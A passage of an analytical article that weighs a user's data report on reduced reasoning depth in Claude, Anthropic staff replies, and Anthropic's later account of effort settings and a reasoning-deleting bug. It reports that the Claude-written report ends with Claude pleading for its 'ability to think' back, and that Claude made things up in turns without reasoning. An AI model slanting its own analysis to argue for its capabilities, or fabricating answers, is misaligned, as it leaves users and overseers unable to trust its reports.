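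Claude's authorship is another reason for caution. The report ends with Claude pleading for the return of its "ability to think", which is not a neutral reading of the data. The February count of requests to the model is also probably incomplete. The report lists 1,498 requests that month but 5,608 user prompts, and each prompt should produce at least one request. This makes at least one comparison suspect, the reported 80-fold rise to 119,341 requests in March. These problems do not make the whole analysis worthless, because scripts can recount interruptions and file reads regardless of who wrote the text.

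Cherny replied on Hacker News as bcherny. Besides the update that had hidden Claude's reasoning from view, he offered two explanations for the apparent drop in Claude's reasoning. Opus 4.6 had launched on February 9 with "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason, and the default effort had dropped in early March to medium, which he described as a sweet spot for most users.

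The report estimated that the length of Claude's reasoning had already fallen by 67% in late February, so the March change cannot explain that earlier drop. The estimate was based on the length of a signature attached to each block of reasoning, which correlated at 0.97 with the length of the reasoning where both were visible. The drop was therefore not just a misreading of hidden text. However, the estimate shows only that Claude's reasoning became shorter, and adaptive thinking was meant to cut unnecessary reasoning.

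Cherny later read five transcripts that another user had submitted. All the requests had used high effort, but the turns in which Claude made things up contained no reasoning, and the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He said the data pointed to adaptive thinking giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning adaptive thinking off temporarily. The user tried this and soon reported similar poor results.

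Anthropic's April 23 account supported part of the complaint. Anthropic called the lower effort setting the wrong tradeoff and confirmed that a bug had been deleting Claude's reasoning, but it did not name adaptive thinking as a cause. The word limits went live on April 16, two weeks after the data in Laurenzo's report ended, and the idle-session bug overlapped with only the last week of that data. InfoQ nevertheless writes that the symptoms in the report align closely with all three changes Anthropic identified.

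Much of the decline came before any of the three changes. The number of files the agent read per edit fell from 21.8 in the week of January 26 to 6.3, 5.2 and then 2.8 in the week of February 16. A new model, a new way of allocating reasoning and new kinds of work could each have contributed. These weeks contain no stable period for calculating control limits. Anthropic could compute the same ratio across thousands of users and compare those who changed models in February with those who did not, which would separate one engineer's habits from a change in the product.
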